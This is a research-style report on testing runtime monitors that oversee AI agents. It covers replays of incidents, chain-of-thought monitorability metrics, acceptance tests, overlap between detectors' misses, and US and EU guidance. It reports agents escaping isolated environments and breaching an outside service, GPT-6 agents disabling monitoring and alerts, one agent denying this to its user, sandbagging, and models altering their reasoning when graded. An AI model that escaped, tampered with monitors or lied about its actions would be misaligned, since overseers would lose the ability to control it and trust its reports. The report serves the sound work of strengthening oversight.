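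This calculation assumes that the later layers detect every bad case in the sample. If they detect only half, the limit doubles to about 120. If they cannot detect some new kind of misbehaviour, the sample will not show that the probes miss it too. This is a serious limitation because OpenAI takes the sample to find out whether the probes detect unfamiliar misbehaviour.

The sample also provides no information about traffic that skips the probes. For frontier training and Codex, the reviewer is the first detector, and measuring its misses requires people to judge a random sample of the conversations it has cleared. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its tests of the system, which could measure these misses if they include cleared conversations.

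### Replaying the July incident

OpenAI tested the expanded system on the recorded behaviour from July. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment, and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. The company believes this would have given staff time to stop the agents before they reached any outside service.

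The replay is good evidence that the monitors would now catch this incident, but weak evidence that they would catch a different one. OpenAI had expanded the system in response to the incident, so the recording was in effect part of the development data. OpenAI also ran the test itself, and nobody has published an independent check. Even without these problems, one success in one trial is compatible with a detection rate as low as 5%.

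The incident was probably easier to detect than most, because a group of agents worked on it for days. A monitor with only a 5% chance of catching an agent acting alone would have a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one of 100 agents, if the chances for each agent were independent.

A replay of an incident also can't measure false alarms, so anyone judging the result needs to know how many alerts the same system raises on ordinary days.

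The test did not cover the human response either. If evaluations are among the workloads whose alerts page staff only during business hours, an alert at 6 p.m. on a Friday would reach nobody until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later. A lead of 30 hours would then be useless unless the system stopped the agents automatically. Some critical alerts can already pause a workload automatically, and OpenAI is working on a safeguard that pauses activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. In August, SecurityWeek described a rule that requires staff to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alert is false, but this rule works only if somebody is there to apply it.

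A fairer replay would use a version of the monitors frozen before July, since nobody could have adjusted it to the incident. OpenAI could likewise replay each new incident to the previous version before making any changes.

An incident in September provides better evidence because nobody knew about it in advance. During a live training run, a model found a way to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. In response, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days, until October 1.

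However, one detected escape is not enough to estimate the monitors' detection rate, because any escapes they missed would not be on record. The quick human response may also be atypical, since frontier training is the only workload that can page staff at any hour.

OpenAI also uses simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Monitors based on its model GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on two related models, Terra and Luna. The company acknowledges this was partly because it had optimized the prompt for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI published no detection rates, so the comparison helps in choosing a model but does not show how much the best one misses.

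All these tests are limited to failures that somebody has already seen or imagined. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long tasks, it failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had not captured.

### Checking that the monitor is running

In October 2026, two of OpenAI's agents weakened parts of the company's internal monitoring system during coding tasks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Teams therefore need to check continually that a monitor is running and that its alerts arrive.

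The easiest check is to count alerts, but this reveals only large failures, and only where alerts are common. The March figures work out to about 6.6 moderate alerts a day. If alerts were independent, a day without any would occur by chance about once in 700 days, so a silent day would be worth investigating. But if a tenth of the traffic stopped reaching the monitor, the monthly count would fall from about 200 to 180. The count's standard deviation is 14, so that drop would not stand out from normal variation.

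A more sensitive check compares the sessions that agents ran with the sessions that the monitor reviewed. Any session without a review is a gap in the monitor's reach. The list of sessions should come from records that the agents cannot change, such as logs of computing use kept on a separate system.

To test whether alerts arrive, the team can plant harmless sessions that should trigger the monitor, and count each test as passed only when a person acknowledges the alert. If the team plants one session an hour and the monitor normally catches 95% of them, one miss could be chance, but two in a row would happen by chance only 0.25% of the time. A complete failure would therefore be clear within about two hours.

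The planted sessions have to take the same route as real traffic. In July, a session sent straight to the detector might well have raised an alert, even though the detector was receiving nothing from the evaluations.

### Whether the reasoning still reveals misbehaviour

OpenAI's reviewer depends partly on the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. If a new model's reasoning reveals less, an unchanged monitor will miss more. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced tests of how much a model's reasoning reveals.

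*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses *monitorability* to mean that a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour from its reasoning. The written reasoning has to contain the relevant information, and the monitor has to understand it, but it does not have to include every step. For example, a model doing long multiplication may leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor that knows this can still follow the working.

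The evaluations are of three kinds. *Intervention* tests change something about a task, such as adding a hint that points to a wrong answer, and check whether the monitor can recognize the effect on the model's behaviour. *Process* tests ask how the model reached its answer. *Outcome-property* tests ask about the result, for example whether the model cheated on a coding task that it could not complete honestly. The basic score is

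g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false-alarm rate)

A monitor that catches 80% of cases with 10% false alarms scores 0.72. One that flags everything or nothing scores zero, and one that flags at random scores at most 0.25.

Intervention tests need an extra step, because the change may not affect the model. The researchers run each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and calculate

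effect = p₁ − p₀

where p₁ is the share of runs that show the behaviour with the change and p₀ the share without it. If a hint raises the share of wrong answers from 10% to 60%, the effect is 50 points, and about five in six of the wrong answers are due to the hint.

The researchers originally kept every problem with a measured effect above zero. But about half of the problems will show a positive effect by chance even if a change has none. Keeping those problems produced a false result in a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Monitorability seemed to drop late in a training run, but the model had largely stopped sandbagging, so the monitor had little to detect.

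Guan and colleagues corrected this by splitting the runs of each problem. They used 60% of the runs to select problems whose effect was more than 1.96 standard errors above zero, then scored the monitor on the other 40%. If fewer than 10% of the problems qualified, they reported no score. The late part of the training run therefore had no score, and the apparent drop disappeared. The runs used for selection and scoring have to be separate for the same reason that calibration and test data do.

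The decline for GPT-6 Astra is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI released the model months after making this correction. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's model card, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from earlier models. Astra's reasoning was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths. Gizmodo adds that Astra was more likely than its predecessors to change how it wrote down its reasoning when it had information that it was being graded.

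OpenAI concludes that models like Astra could evade its reasoning monitors under adversarial conditions. It cautions that the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. It has found no sign of reasoning concealed inside ordinary, unrelated text. Its other tests suggest that Astra violates security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

A model that misbehaves less often can still produce more undetected misbehaviour if the monitor misses a larger share of it. If Astra misbehaved half as often as Sol, but the monitor missed 30% of Astra's misbehaviour and only 10% of Sol's, Astra's undetected misbehaviour would be half as much again as Sol's.

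Lower monitorability also makes it harder to compare models by their alerts. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment as one of three ways to measure how well models behave. If a monitor catches 80 of a model's 100 cases of misbehaviour but only 60 of its successor's 120, alerts fall by a quarter even though misbehaviour rises by a fifth.

Using the monitor in training could make models even harder to monitor. A model that earns less reward when its reasoning reveals misbehaviour may learn to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping, as OpenAI has observed. OpenAI therefore leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the sample in training when a sample sets off a monitor.

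Network logs and similar records do not depend on what a model writes, so they would remain useful if its reasoning became misleading. But in OpenAI's design, the layer that checks these records examines only activity that the reviewer has already flagged, so a model that deceives the reviewer can avoid this check too.

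## How monitor evaluation is organised: stages, responsibilities, standards and law

No single test would have revealed all the monitor failures described so far. Tests of OpenAI's detectors could not have shown that they were switched off in July. A check that they were running would have shown this, but not how much they missed. Teams therefore usually test a monitor in stages, starting with its separate parts and ending with the whole monitoring setup in daily use.

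They have little official guidance on how to do this. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on 87 papers and three workshops for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*. They found that best practices and validated methods are only beginning to emerge. The open questions they list include who should monitor a deployed system, how often and by what methods.

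### From separate parts to daily use

Evaluation usually starts with component tests, in which each detector scores labelled cases that were not used to train or calibrate it. Ferreira and colleagues want these cases to cover every threat identified in the safety analysis, because a monitor may handle one threat well and another badly. For a car's camera, the threats include sensor defects, bad weather and familiar objects that look unusual, such as an overturned truck, or people in winter clothes if the network was trained on summer images. They also include attacks, such as black lines painted on the road to imitate lane markings. Component tests cannot show whether an alarm reaches anyone or whether the detectors all miss the same cases.

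Next, testers test the combined monitor on complete runs, some with planted failures, and measure both whether a detector raised an alarm and whether the response came in time. On October 16, 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for organizations that train and evaluate highly capable AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that operators deliberately attack their controls to find weaknesses, or *red-team* them, before deployment. They recommend using both people and AI systems for this, but AI systems only where actions outside their task could not harm critical systems.

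This stage still covers only failures that somebody thought to plant. Rao and colleagues add that controlled tests cannot reproduce everything that happens in real use, and that some models can detect when someone is evaluating them. Such a model may behave differently during the test.

In a *silent trial*, the monitor receives live traffic and records its alarms, but nobody acts on them. The team labels the alarms and a random sample of the remaining traffic. This gives a realistic false-alarm rate before false alarms can interrupt anyone's work. Suppose staff can handle ten false alarms a day, and the monitor raises 112 in a two-week trial, or eight a day. If the false alarms are independent, the long-run average is between 6.6 and 9.6 a day with 95% confidence, which is within what staff can handle.

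The trial provides much less information about misses. If agents misbehave about once a month, there is a 63% chance that two weeks will contain no misbehaviour. The trial also cannot show how the agent reacts to an alarm, for example whether it tries another route after the monitor blocks a command. A person has to be ready to step in if the monitor records something dangerous, so the trial cannot be completely silent.

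Once alarms have consequences, the team keeps auditing random samples of unflagged traffic. The October practices suggest another source of evidence: *canaries*, decoys such as files or passwords that an agent can reach only by leaving its permitted area. An escape that touches a canary is a known bad case whether or not the monitor flagged it. If canaries reveal 12 escapes and the monitor flagged nine, it caught 75% of them. As with the reports from OpenAI's employees, that rate may not apply to escapes that nobody noticed.

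Audits also need old records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by an executive of the security company Mitiga, mentions a made-up tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police and that went undetected for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have reconstructed what happened.

### When to test again

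Earlier test results can stop being valid when the watched system, its traffic or the monitor changes. Retraining the watched system is enough to cause this. When retraining improved the simulated car's network, its monitor began to miss more crashes.

Some changes are unplanned. The Vanguard USA, citing The Verge, describes the two October incidents in which OpenAI's agents weakened monitoring. A GPT-6 Astra agent removed the monitoring from a user's code because a reference example had none, then denied doing so when the user asked. A GPT-6.1 Sol agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team and justified this by citing an earlier instruction not to send the team Slack messages. A schedule tied to planned releases would not have triggered a test in either case. OpenAI is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring.

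To detect changes in traffic, the team can set limits on the weekly number of alarms. Suppose a monitor flags 0.1% of 20,000 sessions a day, or 140 a week. The standard deviation of the weekly count is about 12. A count below 105 or above 175 should trigger a retest, because it would occur by chance only about once in seven years. But a new attack that never causes an alarm leaves the count unchanged, so the team also needs a fixed date for the next routine test.

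An incident is another reason to test again. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026), the agencies want operators to confirm that monitors, logs and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting any agents. Operators should also verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it. Such a check, like OpenAI's replay of the July attack, is weak evidence of whether the controls would catch the next incident.

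Replays also require good recordings. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarizes a workshop whose participants noted that AI systems can behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Testers therefore need to give the monitor the recorded actions instead of rerunning the agent.

The table gives an example of a test plan based on the cases in the previous sections.

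| Component | Question | Data | Measure | Pass rule | Retest after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction sets | Do they contain the true answer often enough? | New labelled runs from the intended setting | Coverage, overall and by group | Overall coverage within the range that chance allows, and no known group below its limit | Retraining of the forecaster; a new place or season |
| Sequence model | Does it catch faults, including very regular ones? | Normal and faulty runs, all newer than the training data | Miss rate for each type of fault at a fixed false-alarm rate | Every type within its limit | New tools or log format; a lasting change in bits per step |
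| OOD detector | Do its alarms coincide with errors? | Familiar and foreign inputs, with labels for the watched system's errors | Share of errors caught; share of correct answers rejected | Both within their limits | Retraining of the watched system; a new sensor |
| Language-model reviewer | Does it catch misbehaviour without too many false alarms? | Planted misbehaviour; random real sessions | Miss rate; false-alarm rate | At most 10% and 0.1%, each with 95% confidence | A new model, prompt or threshold; new kinds of task |
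| Combined monitor | Does a bad case lead to a response in time? | Planted failures that take the same route as real traffic | Share of failures stopped in time | At least 90%, with 95% confidence | A change to any part; an incident |
| Monitoring reach | Does the monitor receive everything it should? | Session records that agents cannot change | Share of sessions without a review | No unexplained gaps | A new product or workload; an outage |

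### A written acceptance test

A written test fixes the pass rule before anyone has seen the results. For a reviewer that monitors coding agents, it might read as follows:

1. The developers freeze the reviewer's model, prompt and threshold, and record the version of each.
2. People who did not build the reviewer write 200 scenarios in which an agent does something unauthorized. No two scenarios share a template.
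3. The testers draw 17,000 sessions at random from real traffic newer than the calibration data.
4. The reviewer passes if it misses at most 12 of the 200 planted cases and raises at most 10 false alarms on the real sessions.
5. If it fails, the developers may change it, but the next attempt needs new scenarios and new sessions. The testers record every attempt.
6. The result expires when the model, prompt, threshold or watched agent changes, and in any case after six months.

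If the reviewer's true miss rate were 10%, it would miss 12 or fewer of the 200 planted cases only 3.2% of the time, so passing supports the 10% limit with more than 95% confidence. Allowing at most 10 false alarms in 17,000 sessions supports a false-alarm limit of 0.1% with the same confidence. A reviewer that violates either limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, because it has to pass both parts.

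Good reviewers would also often fail the test. A reviewer with a miss rate of 5% and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, each half the allowed limit, would pass only about 61% of the time. A larger sample would raise the pass rate.

People need to label only the sessions the reviewer flags, not all 17,000, because an unflagged session cannot be a false alarm. If a few unflagged sessions are bad, the number of harmless sessions is slightly below 17,000, but the difference is negligible when misbehaviour is rare.

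The record of attempts matters because a bad reviewer can eventually pass by chance. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 10% has a 28% chance of passing the miss test at least once in ten attempts, even with new scenarios each time. Repeated templates also weaken the test. If the 200 cases were five near-copies each of 40 scenarios, they might provide only as much information as 40 independent cases. With 40 cases, the same limit allows no misses.

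The pass rule also limits only the average miss rate. If there are 40 scenarios for each of five kinds of misbehaviour, a reviewer could miss 12 of the 40 for one kind (30%) and still pass. Testers could prevent this by using 200 scenarios for each kind and applying the limit to each kind separately. But a reviewer that misses 5% of every kind would then pass all five tests only 32% of the time, so testers would need still more scenarios or a looser limit.

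### When two detectors miss the same cases

Suppose a monitor has two detectors that each miss 10% of bad cases, and it raises an alarm if either one flags a case. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of bad cases. In general, if the miss rates are m₁ and m₂ and the correlation between misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

When both detectors miss 10% of cases, this is 1% plus 9% times ρ. The table also shows the monitor's miss rate if it raises an alarm only when both detectors flag a case, as some monitors do to reduce false alarms.

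| Correlation between misses | Miss rate if either can raise the alarm | Miss rate if both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 16.3% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Misses can overlap even if two teams built the detectors separately from different data, because some bad cases are hard for any detector. Suppose each detector misses 2% of easy cases and 42% of hard ones, and a fifth of bad cases are hard. Each then has an overall miss rate of 10%. Even if the misses are independent among easy cases and among hard cases, both detectors miss

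0.8 × 0.02² + 0.2 × 0.42² = 3.6%

of all bad cases, more than three times the 1% that simple multiplication gives.

The effect reverses if the detectors are weak on different cases. Suppose each performs poorly on a fifth of cases, and the two groups don't overlap. Only about 0.4% of bad cases then get past both detectors. A second detector that uses different evidence, such as network logs instead of the agent's written reasoning, may therefore reduce misses more than a second reviewer that reads the same text. The October practices similarly recommend that operators investigating incidents verify key facts with people and cross-check them with models from outside the original model's family.

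To measure the overlap, testers run both detectors on the same bad cases and count how many both miss. Here is an example with 200 planted failures:

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 168 | 12 |
| A misses | 12 | 8 |

Each detector misses 20 cases, so they would share about two misses if their misses were independent. They share eight, which would happen by chance only about once in 7,000 such tests. The estimated correlation between their misses is 0.33, and the combined miss rate is 4%, with a 95% range from about 1.7% to 7.7%. To show directly that a pair of detectors misses less than 1% of failures, testers would need about 300 planted failures, each caught by at least one detector.

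The three runway monitors that Dario and colleagues tested missed errors almost independently of one another. If the misses were fully independent, the monitors' separate miss rates would imply that about 100 errors per 1,000 images get past all three, and the actual number was 105. However, two of the monitors predicted errors hardly better than chance, and low overlap in misses is valuable only if each monitor is good on its own.

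Combining detectors also affects the false-alarm rate. If either of two detectors can raise the alarm and each has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the combined rate is between 1% and 2%. Testers therefore also have to measure the combined rate on harmless traffic.

### What official texts ask of the monitor

Many official texts call for monitoring, but few ask for evidence that the monitor works. NIST's October practices, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, do both. The title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs US agencies to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

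Several of the recommendations concern the monitor itself. As National Law Review summarizes them, operators should red-team their monitors and keep agents from accessing or interfering with monitoring processes and logs. They should also assume that the text a monitor reads may contain an attack on it. Language-model reviewers are particularly at risk because they may follow instructions hidden in the text they check. The Vanguard USA adds that operators should set shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, and have external auditors assess their monitoring.

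National Law Review's summary mentions no maximum miss rate or sample size. Under the practices, operators should start a training run or evaluation only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, but those leaders apparently decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could therefore follow the practices with a monitor that misses half of all bad cases, as long as its leaders knew this and accepted it.

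The practices are mainly for training and evaluation, though they may also apply to companies that deploy agents. The practices define a *control incident* as an incident in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's controls. If an attacker hijacks an agent with an injected instruction, the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed, so the hijacking is not a control incident. A team that tested its monitor only on planted control incidents would therefore not test it on hijacked agents.

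The TechRadar article criticizes this definition and notes that the practices name four layers to monitor: the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. It proposes adding the accounts and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts, because the services that receive the agent's requests keep records that the agent does not write. Mitiga sells security services, but the argument is sound, since these records are useful evidence when an agent has altered its own logs.

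The practices are voluntary and expressly not legal guidance, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably, and the new definitions to influence contracts and lawsuits. NIST plans to update its general guidance on incident response and is considering changes to its guidance on logs, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

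NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework is also voluntary. Organizations that follow it evaluate and document how effective their own testing measures and processes are (MEASURE 2.13) and gather feedback on how well their measurements work (MEASURE 4). A runtime monitor is a measuring instrument in this sense, but organizations choose their own method and pass rule.

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its rules for high-risk systems have yet to take effect. They will require providers to test these systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform in use. Providers could do much of the data collection and analysis, which the Act calls *post-market monitoring*, without a runtime alarm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act's rules for those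 models. It lists monitoring of inputs and outputs as one possible safeguard. Safeguards under the code should withstand deliberate attacks, so a monitor used as a safeguard should too.

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks for monitoring to check that a system's inputs and outputs stay within specified limits. The guidance is not binding in itself. The standards ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, and UL 4600, on autonomous products such as self-driving cars, are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

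UL 4600 is built around the *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that safety cases for AI include monitoring. The monitor's measured rates then become part of the argument, as this formula shows for bad sessions that are spread evenly over the traffic:

undetected bad sessions = sessions × base rate × (1 − reach × detection rate)

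Suppose agents run 10 million sessions a year and misbehave in 1 of every 100,000. If the monitor receives 99% of the sessions and catches 90% of the bad ones it receives, about 11 of the 100 bad sessions go undetected. The acceptance test above could support the 90% figure, and a comparison of session records could support the 99% figure. The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is harder to establish, because most of what a company knows about it comes from the monitor's own alarms.

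### Who should run the tests

Developers are best placed to run component tests because they have the data and know how the detector works, so they can repeat the tests after every change. But they also choose the thresholds and often the test cases, and they are likely to miss the same failures in testing that they missed in the design. Xiao, who had not built the text-similarity detector, found the mistake that affected the published error rates of all 21 versions.

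A separate internal team can examine confidential traffic and did not build the monitor. It can also keep the planted cases secret from the developers and from the staff who answer alarms, so that the test measures their normal response. NIST's framework recommends that such internal experts or independent assessors take part in regular assessments. However, the team has the same employer as the developers, and its managers may be under pressure to approve a release.

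Outside testers have less reason to approve a weak monitor, and people outside the company are more likely to believe their results. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found gaps in the traffic that OpenAI's monitors received. But outside testers see only what the company shows them, and a company that pays its testers can choose not to hire them again. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, from the think tank IAPS, recommended that outside testers get enough access, independence, expertise and resources.

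Government bodies avoid the problem of payment but still depend on developers' cooperation. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's role is to evaluate AI systems under voluntary agreements with developers. It concentrates on national security risks, such as hacking and biological weapons, rather than monitors' error rates.

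Outside tests are also infrequent. If a company changes its monitor every month and an outside body tests it once a year, the published result will describe an outdated version for eleven months. The outside body could keep a set of test cases that the developers never see and run each new version of the monitor on it. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests AI models on hidden data, according to ExecutiveGov. The outside body should report only whether a version passed, and replace the cases regularly, because developers who receive detailed results after every attempt can gradually tune the monitor to the hidden cases.
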